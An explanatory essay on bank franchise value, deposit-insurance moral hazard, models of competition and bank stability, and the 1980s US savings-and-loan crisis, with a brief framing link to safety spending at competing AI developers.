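# Franchise value, competition and risk-taking in banking, and what they imply for safety at AI developers

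## How banks fail and what franchise value is

Franchise value is the present value of the future profits that a firm keeps only if it stays in business. Economists who study banks also call it charter value, after the charter, or licence, that a bank loses when the authorities close it. Franchise value is central to a dispute, some forty years old, over whether competition makes banks more dangerous. A bank that expects good profits has a reason to protect them, and competition that reduces those profits may weaken that reason. A similar worry arises about companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, which must decide how much money and time to give to safety while competitors are close behind.

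### Losses, runs and insolvency

Suppose a bank has made loans worth 100, financed with 92 of deposits, which it owes to its customers, and 8 of its owners' money. The 8 is its capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. If borrowers default on 5, capital shrinks to 3 and depositors lose nothing. A loss of 8 uses up the capital. If losses exceed 8, the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns, and someone other than the owners has to bear the difference.

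A bank can also fail because its depositors all want their money at once and it cannot call in its loans overnight. A theory about owners' appetite for risk explains bank failures only if most of them come from bad assets rather than from panics that strike sound banks at random.

The best evidence suggests that banks usually fail because of bad assets. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. The typical failing bank had grown fast, then accumulated bad loans for several years while relying increasingly on expensive borrowed money. A bank in the worst 5% for both solvency and funding had a more than one-in-four chance of failing within three years. Runs were common before federal deposit insurance, when deposits fell by 13% on average just before a failure, compared with 2%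 once insurance was in place. But most of the banks that suffered runs were already insolvent. *Failing Banks* estimates that runs on weak but solvent banks explain less than 8% of the failures before deposit insurance, or 22% if failure itself is assumed to destroy a fifth of a bank's value.

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had both problems. As the San Francisco Fed (2024) recounts, it invested a surge of pandemic-era deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value without any borrower defaulting, and depositors with balances above the insurance limit withdrew their money.

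### Why owners can gain from risk

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. Lenders to ordinary companies protect themselves by charging riskier borrowers higher interest. Deposit insurance, a public guarantee of deposits, removes this check on banks because insured depositors get their money back whatever the bank does with it. The result is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss.

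The insurer could in principle replace the missing check by charging risky banks a higher premium, but the American insurer did not do this for nearly sixty years. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 1933 law creating the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) required a flat rate, initially about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. Risk-based premiums began in 1993, but they ranged only from 23 to 31 cents, and for almost a decade afterwards more than 95% of banks paid nothing.

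The bank described above shows how a flat premium affects incentives. Suppose its owners can choose among four loan books, each with an even chance of turning out well or badly. The example leaves out interest and the premium itself.

| Loan book | Value if it goes well | Value if it goes badly | Owners' average payoff | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Risky | 120 | 80 | 14 | 6 |
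| Very risky | 140 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Risky and unprofitable | 115 | 75 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

With the risky book, the owners keep 28 in the good case (120 less the 92 owed to depositors) and nothing in the bad case, where the insurer pays the missing 12. The risky loans are worth 100 on average, the same as the safe ones, but the owners come out 6 ahead on average, at the insurer's expense. The last row is more troubling, because its loans lose 5 on average and the owners still prefer them to the safe book.

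Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, recognised this arrangement as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. A put option gains value as the price of the thing becomes more volatile. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, describes deposit insurance as giving the bank the right to sell its assets to the insurer for the amount it owes depositors. The standard formula for pricing options therefore also applies to the guarantee. For the bank in the example, inspected after one year, the formula gives a value of roughly 0.1 if the loans' annual volatility is 5%, and about eleven times as much, roughly 1.1, if it is 10%.

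More capital weakens the temptation because the owners bear more of any loss. Furlong and Keeley, two economists at the San Francisco Fed, worked through an example in which a bank with $500 of capital gains nothing from extra borrowing until its assets exceed $2,000, because up to that point it can repay depositors even in the bad case. Beyond that, each extra dollar borrowed raises both the guarantee's value to the owners and the reward for switching to riskier assets. Fegatelli objects that the option is part of the owners' limited liability, already counted in the value of their shares, and that treating it as separate makes Furlong and Keeley's model incoherent. The objection affects how far simple capital requirements can be trusted, but not who pays in the table's bad cases.

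### What owners lose when a bank closes

Many insured banks gamble less than their supervisors would allow, because their owners would lose a valuable business if the bank failed. McCulloch reasoned that owners abandon a bank once its assets fall below its debts, but he set aside the value of the bank's charter and customer relationships. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, took the charter's value into account. Owners of an insolvent bank lose the right to go on banking, and if that right is valuable enough, their best strategy is to be extremely cautious. As it loses value, gambling becomes the better strategy, and Marcus warned that deregulation would reduce its value by making it easier for new banks to enter the market. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the idea with data on American banks and made it famous.

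The profits that count are rents: profit above what is needed to keep capital and labour in the business. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, define franchise value in this way, as the present value of expected gains beyond all costs, the cost of capital included. Ordinary profit does not qualify, since owners could earn it elsewhere after a closure. If a bank earns a constant rent π each year and its owners discount the future at a rate r, the discounted sum of all those years is

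V = π / r

A rent of 1.5 a year at a discount rate of 10% is therefore worth 15. The owners of the example bank now weigh the 6 they gain from the risky loan book against an even chance of losing V. The gamble pays only if V is below 12, so with a franchise worth 15 they choose the safe loans. If new competitors halve the rent, V falls to 7.5 and they choose the risky ones. Impatience has the same effect, because at a discount rate of 15% the original rent is worth only 10. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking* (Suarez, 1994) points out that perfect competition drives rents to zero, so the threat of closure does not deter risk-taking at all.

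The oldest source of the rents is limited entry. Before the 1970s American banks could not in practice expand across state lines, and about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders, so many banks faced few local rivals. Demsetz and colleagues distinguish this market-wide protection from advantages that belong to a single bank. Some banks have lower operating costs. Others have lent to the same firms for years and know things about them that outsiders don't, which makes the loans cheaper to arrange and the customers harder for rivals to win. New competitors erode the market-wide protection first, and a well-run bank may even gain when the barriers fall.

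Cheap deposits are another source of franchise value, and perhaps the largest today. Banks pay many depositors less than the market interest rate, and the value of being able to do so is called the deposit franchise. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl, in *How to value the deposit franchise*, treat it as an income stream. For each dollar of deposits that never leaves, it is worth 1 − β − c/r, where β is the fraction of any rise in market rates that banks pass on to depositors, c is the yearly cost of branches and service per dollar of deposits, and r is the long-term interest rate. With β at 0.2, c at 2%, r at 4% and deposits that stay for ten years on average, the deposit franchise of all American banks was worth about $1.7 trillion in early 2023. Two years earlier, with long-term rates at 2.5%, the same calculation gave zero. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and the effect of higher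 rates on total franchise value is disputed. DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024), in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, also count the fixed spreads that banks earn on lending, and conclude that total franchise value falls when rates rise. The deposit franchise can also disappear quickly, because a bank loses the income when depositors leave.

Franchise value that comes from government guarantees does not encourage caution, because it is largely the value of the put option, which grows with risk. Thomson, in *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares*, includes mispriced deposit insurance and subsidised government loans among the components of charter value. His example is Beverly Hills Savings and Loan, a Californian mortgage lender. About a month before regulators closed it in 1985, its shares were worth $19.21 million, although the book value of its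 equity was minus $58.091 million. Thomson attributes the difference to investors pricing in the regulators' willingness to let an insolvent lender keep operating.

### What franchise value is not

Franchise value is different from margin, capital and slack, though people often confuse them, and a firm can have any of these without the others. A margin is current income minus current cost per unit, which for a bank is mainly the gap between the rate it earns on loans and the rate it pays on deposits. A bank whose local monopoly ends next month may have a high margin and almost no franchise value. Capital is money the owners have already put in. A new bank in a crowded city can have plenty of capital and no prospect of rents. If it closes while solvent, the owners get their capital back. They cannot withdraw franchise value in this way, and it does not pay depositors after a failure. Demsetz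 and colleagues argue that franchise value restrains risk-taking more steadily than capital does, because capital shrinks in bad times whereas a low-cost bank keeps its advantage throughout the business cycle.

Slack is the money, staff time or computing power that a firm has beyond what it needs to survive and keep its place in the market. A start-up that has just raised more cash than it can use has slack, even if no company in its line of business will ever earn a rent. A bank with loyal customers and an overworked staff has franchise value but little slack. Slack determines what a firm can do about safety, while franchise value affects whether its owners want to do it.

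Because franchise value does not appear on the balance sheet, researchers infer it from share prices, usually through Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement or book value of its assets. In an example from Demsetz and colleagues, a bank has a market value of $520 million and assets that would cost $500 million to replace, so its q is 1.04 and its franchise value is $20 million. But market value also includes the value of the public guarantee, as Beverly Hills shows, so a bank can have a high q because it has a lot to lose or because it has a lot of insurance to exploit.

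### Measuring competition and risk

Competition is even harder to observe, so researchers often use concentration or contestability as a proxy. Concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold. Contestability is how easily new firms can enter, whether or not any have. A town with one bank is as concentrated as a market can be, but if any outside bank can open a branch there, the existing bank risks losing customers when it charges too much. Conversely, a state with hundreds of small banks looks unconcentrated even if the law confines each bank to its own county and customers have no real choice.

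The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Four equal banks give 2,500 (four times 25 squared), and a monopoly gives 10,000. The Lerner index measures competition more directly. It is price minus marginal cost, divided by price, so a loan that earns 5% and costs the bank 4% scores 0.2, and perfect competition gives zero. However, economists must estimate the marginal cost, and an unusually efficient bank can look like a monopolist. Other studies use changes in entry rules, such as the date on which a state first admitted outside banks. These changes measure contestability, and their timing did not depend on an individual bank's health.

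Many studies measure risk with the Z-score, which is a bank's average return on assets plus its ratio of capital to assets, all divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank that earns 1%, holds 8% capital and has a standard deviation of 1.5% scores 6, so its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. Profits raise both the Z-score and the Lerner index, so some correlation between market power and measured safety is close to automatic. Share-price volatility avoids accounting figures and reflects every kind of risk that investors can see, but it is available only for listed banks. Failure is the outcome people care about, but it is rare in calm periods, and regulators decide when it happens.

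Economists have defended three positions on how competition affects bank stability. The competition-fragility view, which descends from Marcus and Keeley, is that more competition makes banks take more risk and fail more often, mainly because it reduces their franchise value. The competition-stability view is that competition makes banks safer by lowering loan rates, because firms that pay less interest are less likely to gamble or default. The third view is that competition can have either effect, depending on the market and the regulations. Vives (2018), in *Competition and Stability in Modern Banking*, describes a U-shaped relation in which the risk of failure first falls and then rises as competition increases, and he argues that better regulation can ease the trade-off between competition and stability.

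## The case that competition makes banks fragile

The competition-fragility view rests on four premises:

- Failure ends the rents, because the authorities close an insolvent bank or take it away from its owners.
- Competition shrinks the rents.
- The owners, or managers acting for them, choose how much risk the bank takes.
- Somebody else bears part of the loss when a risk turns out badly.

Together these imply that competition reduces what owners lose if their bank fails, while leaving them most of the gain from a gamble that succeeds. Keeley expected owners to respond by having their banks hold riskier assets and less capital.

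### When prudence pays

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the argument into a model of a bank that faces the same choice every year. They wrote after the East Asian crisis of 1997 and wanted to know whether financial liberalisation had contributed to it.

Each year the bank offers a deposit rate, and insured depositors decide where to put their money. The bank then invests in either a prudent asset or a gambling asset, which pays more if it succeeds but less on average. At the end of the year a regulator inspects the books and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors, while the others continue to the next year. The regulator can see a loss after it happens but cannot see which asset the bank chose.

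The bank stays prudent only if the one-year gain from gambling is no larger than the chance of failure times the discounted future profit:

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ) × δV

Here π_P is the yearly profit from the prudent asset, π_G is the expected profit from the gamble, and θ is the probability that the gamble succeeds. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar due next year, and δV is today's value of all prudent profits from next year onwards.

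Consider a bank with 100 of deposits and no capital. It can make safe loans, which earn 5 a year, or take a gamble that earns 8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the bank with assets of 70. The safe loans turn 100 into 105. The gamble turns it into 104.2 on average (0.9 × 108 plus 0.1 × 70), so it wastes 0.8 compared with safe lending.

If the bank pays depositors 2%, safe lending earns the owners 3 a year. The gamble earns them 6 with probability 0.9, or 5.4 on average, so they gain 2.4 by gambling. That gain comes from the insurer, who has a one-in-ten chance of having to cover a shortfall of 32. The insurer therefore expects to pay 3.2, of which 2.4 goes to the owners and 0.8 is wasted. But gambling also puts the owners' future profits at risk. With a discount factor of 0.9 (a discount rate of about 11%), a profit of 3 a year starting next year is worth 27. A one-in-ten chance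 of losing it costs the owners 2.7, which is more than the 2.4 they gain by gambling, so they lend safely.

| Deposit rate | Yearly profit from safe loans | Gain from gambling | Value of future profits | Expected loss of future profits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 2.3 | 36 | 3.6 | Safe |
| 2% | 3 | 2.4 | 27 | 2.7 | Safe |
| 2.3% | 2.7 | 2.43 | 24.3 | 2.43 | Indifferent |
| 3% | 2 | 2.5 | 18 | 1.8 | Gamble |
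| 5% | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | Gamble |

As the deposit rate rises, the gain from gambling barely changes, but the value of future profits falls by 9 for each percentage point. The bank switches from prudence to gambling when the deposit rate reaches 2.3%. A more patient bank would switch at a higher rate. Hellmann and colleagues show that as the discount factor approaches 1, a bank can pay depositors almost everything its assets earn and still have reason to be prudent.

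### How competition pushes up the deposit rate

In the model, the strength of competition is the elasticity of a bank's deposits, ε, which is the percentage by which they grow when the bank raises its deposit rate by 1%. A prudent bank without capital pays depositors its return on assets multiplied by ε/(1 + ε). If its assets earn 5%, it pays 2% when ε is two-thirds and 3% when ε is 1.5. The bank in the example therefore stops being prudent once ε passes about 0.85.

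Hellmann and colleagues argue that liberalisation makes depositors much more willing to move between banks but does not lead the public to save much more. Banks therefore mostly bid for each other's customers, and the higher deposit rates reduce every bank's franchise value.

Allen and Gale (2003), in *Competition and Financial Stability*, reach the same conclusion with a model in which banks have no future profits to lose. Banks compete for deposits, and the rate they must pay rises with the total they collect. Each bank chooses a target return. The higher the target, the lower the probability of achieving it, and a bank that misses gets nothing. In equilibrium each bank's margin, the target return minus the deposit rate, equals the amount by which its own borrowing pushes up its deposit costs. As the number of banks grows, each has less effect on the market rate, so margins shrink towards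 zero. A bank that earns almost nothing when its loans succeed loses little by making success less likely, so it aims for a higher return.

Suppose the probability of success falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the target rises, and the deposit rate rises in proportion to total deposits. With n banks, the probability that a bank's investments succeed is then 1/(n + 2), which is a third for a monopolist, a quarter with two banks and a twelfth with ten. Even the monopolist takes too much risk, because the average return is highest when the probability of success is one half.

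Those figures are not estimates, and Allen and Gale advise treating the results with caution. They show that risk still rises to its maximum if banks pay an insurance premium that exactly covers the insurer's average cost, provided the insurer sets the premium in advance and charges every bank the same. They conclude that a regulator who cares only about total surplus would never allow unlimited entry and might want quite few banks.

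### Why capital may not be enough

The usual remedy is to make owners put up more capital. Hellmann and colleagues accept that enough capital always prevents gambling, but they think the amount needed is wastefully large because capital has two opposite effects. It puts the owners' own money at risk, which discourages gambling, but it also costs more than the bank's loans earn, which lowers yearly profit and therefore franchise value.

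Suppose the example bank pays 3% on deposits and a regulator makes it hold 10 of capital, on which shareholders require a 12% return. The owners now lose their 10 if the gamble fails, and the gain from gambling drops from 2.5 to 1.72. But the capital earns only 5% in safe loans, so yearly profit falls from 2 to 1.3 and the expected loss of future profits from gambling falls from 1.8 to 1.17. The bank still gambles, because the gain still exceeds the expected loss, though by a smaller margin. If shareholders required 15%, yearly profit would fall to 1 and the expected loss to 0.9, and the bank would have a stronger incentive to gamble than with no capital. In this example, the capital requirement strengthens that incentive once shareholders require a return above about 13.7%.

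This argument depends on capital being expensive. If shareholders required no more than the 5% that safe loans earn, holding capital would discourage gambling without reducing franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that if capital were free, regulators would demand plenty of it and banks would not object. They add that imposing a requirement on every bank at once raises demand for a limited supply of equity, which pushes up its cost and reduces franchise value further.

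Their other reason for doubting capital requirements is that a gambling bank competes harder for deposits. At a deposit rate of 2.3%, the example bank is indifferent between its two assets if its deposits stay at 100. Suppose it could attract 7% more deposits by offering 2.5%. It would then earn slightly less by investing prudently, 2.675 instead of 2.7, but could expect to earn more by gambling, 5.30 instead of 5.13, because each extra deposit earns a bigger margin for as long as the gamble succeeds. The bank therefore raises its rate and gambles. To prevent this, the regulator has to require more capital than would stop a bank with fixed deposits from gambling. The prediction resembles Correia, Luck and Verner's finding that the typical failing bank in the American record had grown fast on expensive funding.

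Hellmann and colleagues therefore favour a ceiling on deposit rates, which raises margins directly and stops a gambling bank from outbidding its rivals. They prove that replacing any policy of capital requirements alone with some mixture of a lower requirement and a ceiling makes banks better off without hurting depositors or the insurer. Limiting the number of banks also raises franchise value, but it doesn't stop a gambling bank from bidding for deposits.

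The ceiling need not hold down the rates that prudent banks pay. If competition among prudent banks leads them to pay 2%, a ceiling of 2.2% doesn't affect their customers but still limits what a gambling bank can offer. Hellmann and colleagues suggest setting the ceiling at a fixed premium over the yield on government debt of the same maturity, so that it moves with inflation. American ceilings in the 1970s did not, and when inflation rose above them after the 1973 oil shock, depositors had reason to take their money elsewhere. Banks also competed for deposits with free toasters and extra branches, which used up part of the rents the ceilings created.

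The proof that combining a capital requirement with a ceiling is always better applies only to the basic version of the model. Once the returns on loans and capital respond to policy, a lower capital requirement can leave borrowers worse off, so the paper no longer claims that everyone gains. It still supports a ceiling as a useful second instrument.

### Repullo's reply

Repullo (2002), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking*, accepts all four premises but rejects the claim that capital requirements reduce franchise value. He models banks spaced evenly around a circle, with depositors who find it costly to travel to them. Market power is measured by the travel cost divided by the number of banks. All banks gamble when market power is low and are prudent when it is high. In between, either outcome can persist, because rivals that gamble offer high deposit rates,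 which a prudent bank has to compete with.

When a regulator raises capital requirements, every bank's costs rise together and every bank lowers its deposit rate by the same amount. Depositors pay for the capital, profits stay where they were, and franchise value doesn't change. Capital then has only its useful effect. The example bank shows the difference:

| Situation | Yearly profit from safe loans | Gain from gambling | Expected loss of future profits | Choice |
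|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capital, deposits at 3% | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | Gamble |
| 10 of capital at 12%, deposits still at 3% | 1.3 | 1.72 | 1.17 | Gamble |
| 10 of capital at 12%, deposits down to 2.3% | 2 | 1.65 | 1.8 | Safe |

(The figures leave out any deposits a gambling bank could win by raising its rate, which Repullo includes in his own analysis.)

The disagreement is mainly about whether banks can pass the cost of capital on to depositors. In Repullo's model they can pass on all of it, because depositors have nowhere else to put their money and the total amount of deposits is fixed. He says that some of his results may not hold if such assumptions change. Where savers can easily move into money-market funds, banks would probably have to absorb part of the cost and so lose some franchise value.

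Repullo also questions Hellmann and colleagues' assumption that shareholders can discount the future at one rate while new capital costs the bank another. He argues that if outside capital cost more than the shareholders' discount rate, they would reinvest their profits until they no longer needed outside capital. He therefore makes the two rates equal. In the example, that would put the cost of capital at about 11%, below the 13.7% at which capital becomes counterproductive, so more capital would help even with fixed deposit rates.

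A ceiling on deposit rates may have to be negative if the gamble is tempting enough. If the gamble in the example paid 11 instead of 8, and left only 50 when it failed, it would still earn slightly less on average than safe loans. But to keep the bank prudent, the ceiling would have to be −0.4%, and depositors would be paying the bank to hold their money. Uniform capital requirements can also push deposit rates below zero, so Repullo prefers requirements that rise with the riskiness of the assets. In his model, a capital requirement on the gambling asset alone keeps banks in safe loans, so they don't have to hold any capital. But the regulator cannot see which asset a bank has chosen, so the rule works only if banks have reason to report their risks truthfully.

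### When failure does not end the rents

Suarez examined the premise that a bank loses its rents when it fails. In his model, a bank has a local monopoly over deposits and chooses its deposits, capital and asset risk every year. Earlier economists had taken the value of the charter as given, but he calculated it from the bank's future choices, which depend on the rules and on its market power.

The bank takes either no risk or as much as regulators permit, because a moderate gamble endangers the franchise without gaining much at the insurer's expense. Small changes in competition, regulation or interest rates can therefore build up for years with no visible effect, then switch a bank from no risk to the maximum. Its share price may give no warning, because if looser limits on risk cause the switch, the bank's value rises just as it becomes dangerous. A whole industry would change more gradually,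 since banks with less market power would switch first.

The threat of closure deters risk-taking much less if the owners may save an insolvent bank by adding money. Suppose the franchise is worth 27. Under strict closure, a shortfall of 1 costs the owners all 27, so they keep the bank well away from insolvency. If they can pay the shortfall and keep the bank, it costs them only 1. A shortfall of 60 still costs them no more than 27, because they would give up the bank instead of paying. The option to pay therefore reduces the owners' losses from small shortfalls without increasing their losses from large ones, and Suarez proves that the bank then takes the maximum risk unless its market power is large relative to the interest rate. Stricter limits on capital or assets restrict what the bank can do, but they don't change its preference for maximum risk.

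The same reasoning applies to banks that authorities consider too big to fail. If the owners expect a rescue, even very large rents will not restrain them. Suarez would keep the bank running but remove its owners, paying them only what the bank's tangible assets would fetch above its debts. The incentive works only if the owners lose the franchise, whether or not the bank closes.

### Rents, rivals and depositors

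The premise that competition shrinks rents doesn't account for the rents a bank can gain when a competitor fails. In a model by Perotti and Suarez that Allen and Gale describe, two banks share a market, and if one fails, the other temporarily has a monopoly. A bank that lends prudently while its rival gambles has a good chance of gaining that monopoly, which makes both banks more careful. The effect depends on how quickly the authorities let a new bank in. Repullo assumes that a replacement enters at once, so the surviving bank never gains a monopoly.

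Rents also depend on interest rates, not just competition. In Suarez's model, higher interest rates push banks towards risk by making owners discount the future more heavily. Martinez-Miera and Repullo, in *Interest Rates, Market Power and Financial Stability*, study lenders that are supposed to monitor their borrowers and whose depositors are uninsured. They find that *lower* safe rates squeeze margins and increase risk-taking when lenders have little market power, and that the effect reverses when they have a lot. A fall in franchise value during a period of deregulation may therefore have causes other than deregulation.

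Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, vary who bears the loss when a bank fails. In their model, two banks compete for deposits in a single period, so neither has future profits to protect. If depositors are uninsured and can see how risky each bank is, they demand compensation for any extra risk, and the bank gains nothing by taking it. If they cannot see the risk, a bank cannot credibly promise restraint and takes the maximum risk. Banks also take the maximum risk when deposits are insured at a flat premium, even if everyone can see the risk, because insured depositors have no reason to care about it. The premise that others bear the loss can therefore hold without a public guarantee, as Hellmann and colleagues also found for their own model. Insurance priced according to each bank's risk removes the subsidy to risk-taking, as long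 as the insurer sets the premium after the bank has chosen its assets.

With a flat premium, asset risk in this model is at its maximum whether competition is weak or strong, but competition still makes banks more fragile by raising the deposit rate. Suppose a bank with no capital holds assets whose return is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5% and 15%. If it promises depositors 2%, it fails whenever the return is below 2%, which happens 35% of the time. If competition forces it to promise 4%, it fails 45% of the time with the same assets. This version of the argument doesn't require owners to respond to competition by choosing riskier loans. Boyd and De Nicolò's objection that borrowers rather than banks choose the risk therefore doesn't apply, unless competition also changes what borrowers do.

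Matutes and Vives find that competition between banks can be too strong or too weak. A bank ignores the harm its failure does to others, which leads it to pay too much for deposits, while market power leads it to pay too little. Where failures do a lot of harm and competition is intense, deposit rates are too high, and a regulator may need to limit either deposit rates or the amount of deposits, and also restrict banks' assets directly. Where failures do little harm and banks have a lot of market power, the regulator may do better to encourage entry. Matutes and Vives are less confident about ceilings on deposit rates than Hellmann and colleagues, because to set one correctly the regulator would have to know how readily depositors switch banks, what return they would accept elsewhere, how risky banks' investments are and how much a failure harms society.

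## The 1980s: deregulation and the savings-and-loan crisis

The competition-fragility view owes much of its influence to events in the United States in the 1980s. Congress and the states loosened the rules on banks and on savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, which take deposits and specialise in home mortgages. By early 1992 more than 1,100 thrifts had failed. Competition reduced rents and risk-taking followed, as the theory predicts. But most thrifts had lost their capital before Congress loosened their rules, and owners with no capital left have reason to gamble however little competition they face.

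### How thrifts lost their capital

The rules that protected banks and thrifts dated from the 1930s. Congress let the Federal Reserve cap the interest banks paid depositors, under Regulation Q, and regulators decided who could open a new bank or thrift. Thrifts got their own deposit insurer in 1934, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which charged premiums unrelated to risk. Congress extended the rate ceilings to thrifts in 1966.

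Brewer and Mondschean's *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* describes how thrifts operating under these rules came to lend for decades at a fixed rate, using money that depositors could withdraw at any time. This was profitable as long as deposit rates stayed below mortgage rates, but it exposed thrifts to any large rise in interest rates. A thirty-year mortgage of 100 at 8% is worth about 72 once new mortgages pay 12%. A thrift with 5 of capital for every 100 of such mortgages, and no other assets, is then deeply insolvent even if every borrower pays on time. Accounting rules hid the loss by letting the thrift keep each mortgage on its books at 100.

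In the late 1970s, inflation and then the Federal Reserve's effort to stop it pushed short-term interest rates far above the ceilings on deposit rates. Savers moved their money into Treasury bills and money-market funds, which offered market rates even to small savers. To stop the outflow, regulators let thrifts sell six-month certificates from November 1978, with rates that followed the Treasury bill rate. This slowed the withdrawals, but thrifts then paid market rates on much of their funding, while over 80% of their assets were fixed-rate mortgages from earlier years. The industry lost about 0.7% of its assets in 1981 and 0.6% in 1982. By then about two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent at market values. Tangible capital, which excludes goodwill, fell from 5.2% of the industry's assets at the start of the decade to 0.55% at the end of 1982.

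Thrifts had few ways to protect themselves. Outside California, hardly any could offer adjustable-rate mortgages before 1979, and regulators did not let them hedge with financial futures until July 1981.

Competition contributed to the losses even at this stage. If savers had had nowhere else to put their money, thrifts could have kept paying the ceiling rate, and their old mortgages would have stayed profitable. But these losses came directly from having to pay more for deposits, not from owners choosing to take more risk because they had less to protect.

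### Deregulation and delay

The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began a six-year phase-out of the rate ceilings. According to a Cato Institute article, a last-minute deal in Congress also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 then let thrifts lend more on commercial property and make more loans unrelated to property. Policymakers hoped that these broader powers would help thrifts diversify and earn enough to recover. Some states were already more permissive, including Texas, which gave the thrifts it chartered some of the broadest investment powers in the country.

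These laws increased competition for deposits by removing the ceilings, and in theory more competition gives owners a motive to gamble. They also widened investment powers, which gave owners more ways to gamble, whatever their motive.

Regulators also cut the capital that thrifts needed to stay open from 5% of assets to 3%, and let capital include items that could not absorb a loss, such as certificates that the regulator itself had issued. When a healthy thrift took over a failing one, it could record the gap between the price and the failing thrift's market value as goodwill. Mergers that regulators arranged in the early 1980s added more than $20 billion of this goodwill to the industry's books.

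Allowing an insolvent institution to stay open is called forbearance, and FSLIC had too little money to do much else. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 705 thrifts were insolvent on the tangible measure in 1985. They held $358 billion of assets, a third of the industry's total, while FSLIC's reserves were $4.6 billion. There was also little political pressure to close them. The Chicago Fed's *What We Know About the Deposit Insurance Problem* (1990) points out that shareholders lobbied to keep insolvent thrifts open, while insured depositors had no reason to lobby for closure. *Reforming Deposit Insurance* (1990) argues that the way Congress had set up FSLIC decades earlier made a crisis inevitable, because it encouraged both regulators and managers to put off dealing with insolvency.

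The FDIC's figures show how much more expensive failures became:

| Year | Failures | Assets of failed thrifts ($ billion) | Estimated cost ($ billion) | Cost as share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 12% |
| 1981 | 34 | 19.6 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1982 | 73 | 22.2 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 1983 | 51 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 1984 | 26 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 1985 | 54 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 1986 | 65 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 52% |
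| 1987 | 59 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 38% |
| 1988 | 190 | 98.1 | 46.7 | 48% |

Thrift failures from 1980 to 1983 cost about 7 cents per dollar of assets, and those from 1985 to 1988 cost about 45 cents. Interest rates fell between the two periods, which raised the value of old mortgages, so the later losses must have come largely from newer and riskier assets. The comparison somewhat overstates the change because regulators chose which thrifts to close, and in 1982 alone they also arranged 184 mergers, some of which only postponed the cost.

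By early 1989 the Treasury estimated that FSLIC was insolvent by about $90 billion. The San Francisco Fed's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989) put the combined net worth of all solvent thrifts at only $34 billion, so the industry could not have covered the shortfall even if the government had taken all of that net worth.

The clean-up began in August 1989 with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. The act committed public money, abolished FSLIC, and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to sell or close insolvent thrifts. The San Francisco Fed's *FIRREA and Deposit Insurance Reform* (1989) lists the act's other main provisions as stricter capital requirements and stronger powers to restrict risky activities and close insolvent thrifts promptly. The Resolution Trust Corporation had dealt with 602 thrifts by February 1992.

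Published estimates of the total cost ranged from under $100 billion to $500 billion. Curry and Shibut's official accounting, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, puts it at about $153 billion for the 1,043 thrifts that failed between 1986 and 1995. Taxpayers paid about $124 billion of that, and the thrift industry paid the rest.

### Keeley's explanation

Keeley asked why the United States had flat-rate deposit insurance for almost fifty years before failures became common. He argued that limits on entry and on deposit rates had made a bank charter worth protecting, until competition reduced its value.

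He tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. All were publicly traded, so he could use Tobin's q to measure their franchise value. The average q fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. The timing fits his explanation, but inflation and a weak stock market depressed the value of many companies in the 1970s, including some that faced no new competition.

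State branching laws offered a better test because states relaxed them at different times, so banks in one state lost their protection from competition while similar banks elsewhere kept it. Jayaratne and Strahan report in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* that only fourteen states allowed statewide branching in 1975, but all but three did by 1990. Keeley found that q fell where states relaxed their restrictions, which supports the claim that competition reduces franchise value.

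He then examined whether franchise value affected risk. Banks with a higher q had more capital relative to their assets. Among 77 of the companies between 1984 and 1986, those with a higher q also paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. These certificates exceeded the insurance limit, so their holders could lose money if the bank failed, and they demanded higher interest from risky banks. Both results were statistically strong.

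The result for capital is partly arithmetic, because Keeley measured capital at market value. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets on its books and owes 94. If its shares are worth 6, its q is 1 and its capital ratio is 6%. If investors decide that its franchise is worth another 2, the shares rise to 8, q rises to 1.02 and the capital ratio rises to 7.8%, although the bank has done nothing. The result for certificates of deposit avoids this problem, but losses a bank has already made can cause both a low q and a high interest rate, because bad loans reduce its share price and frighten uninsured depositors.

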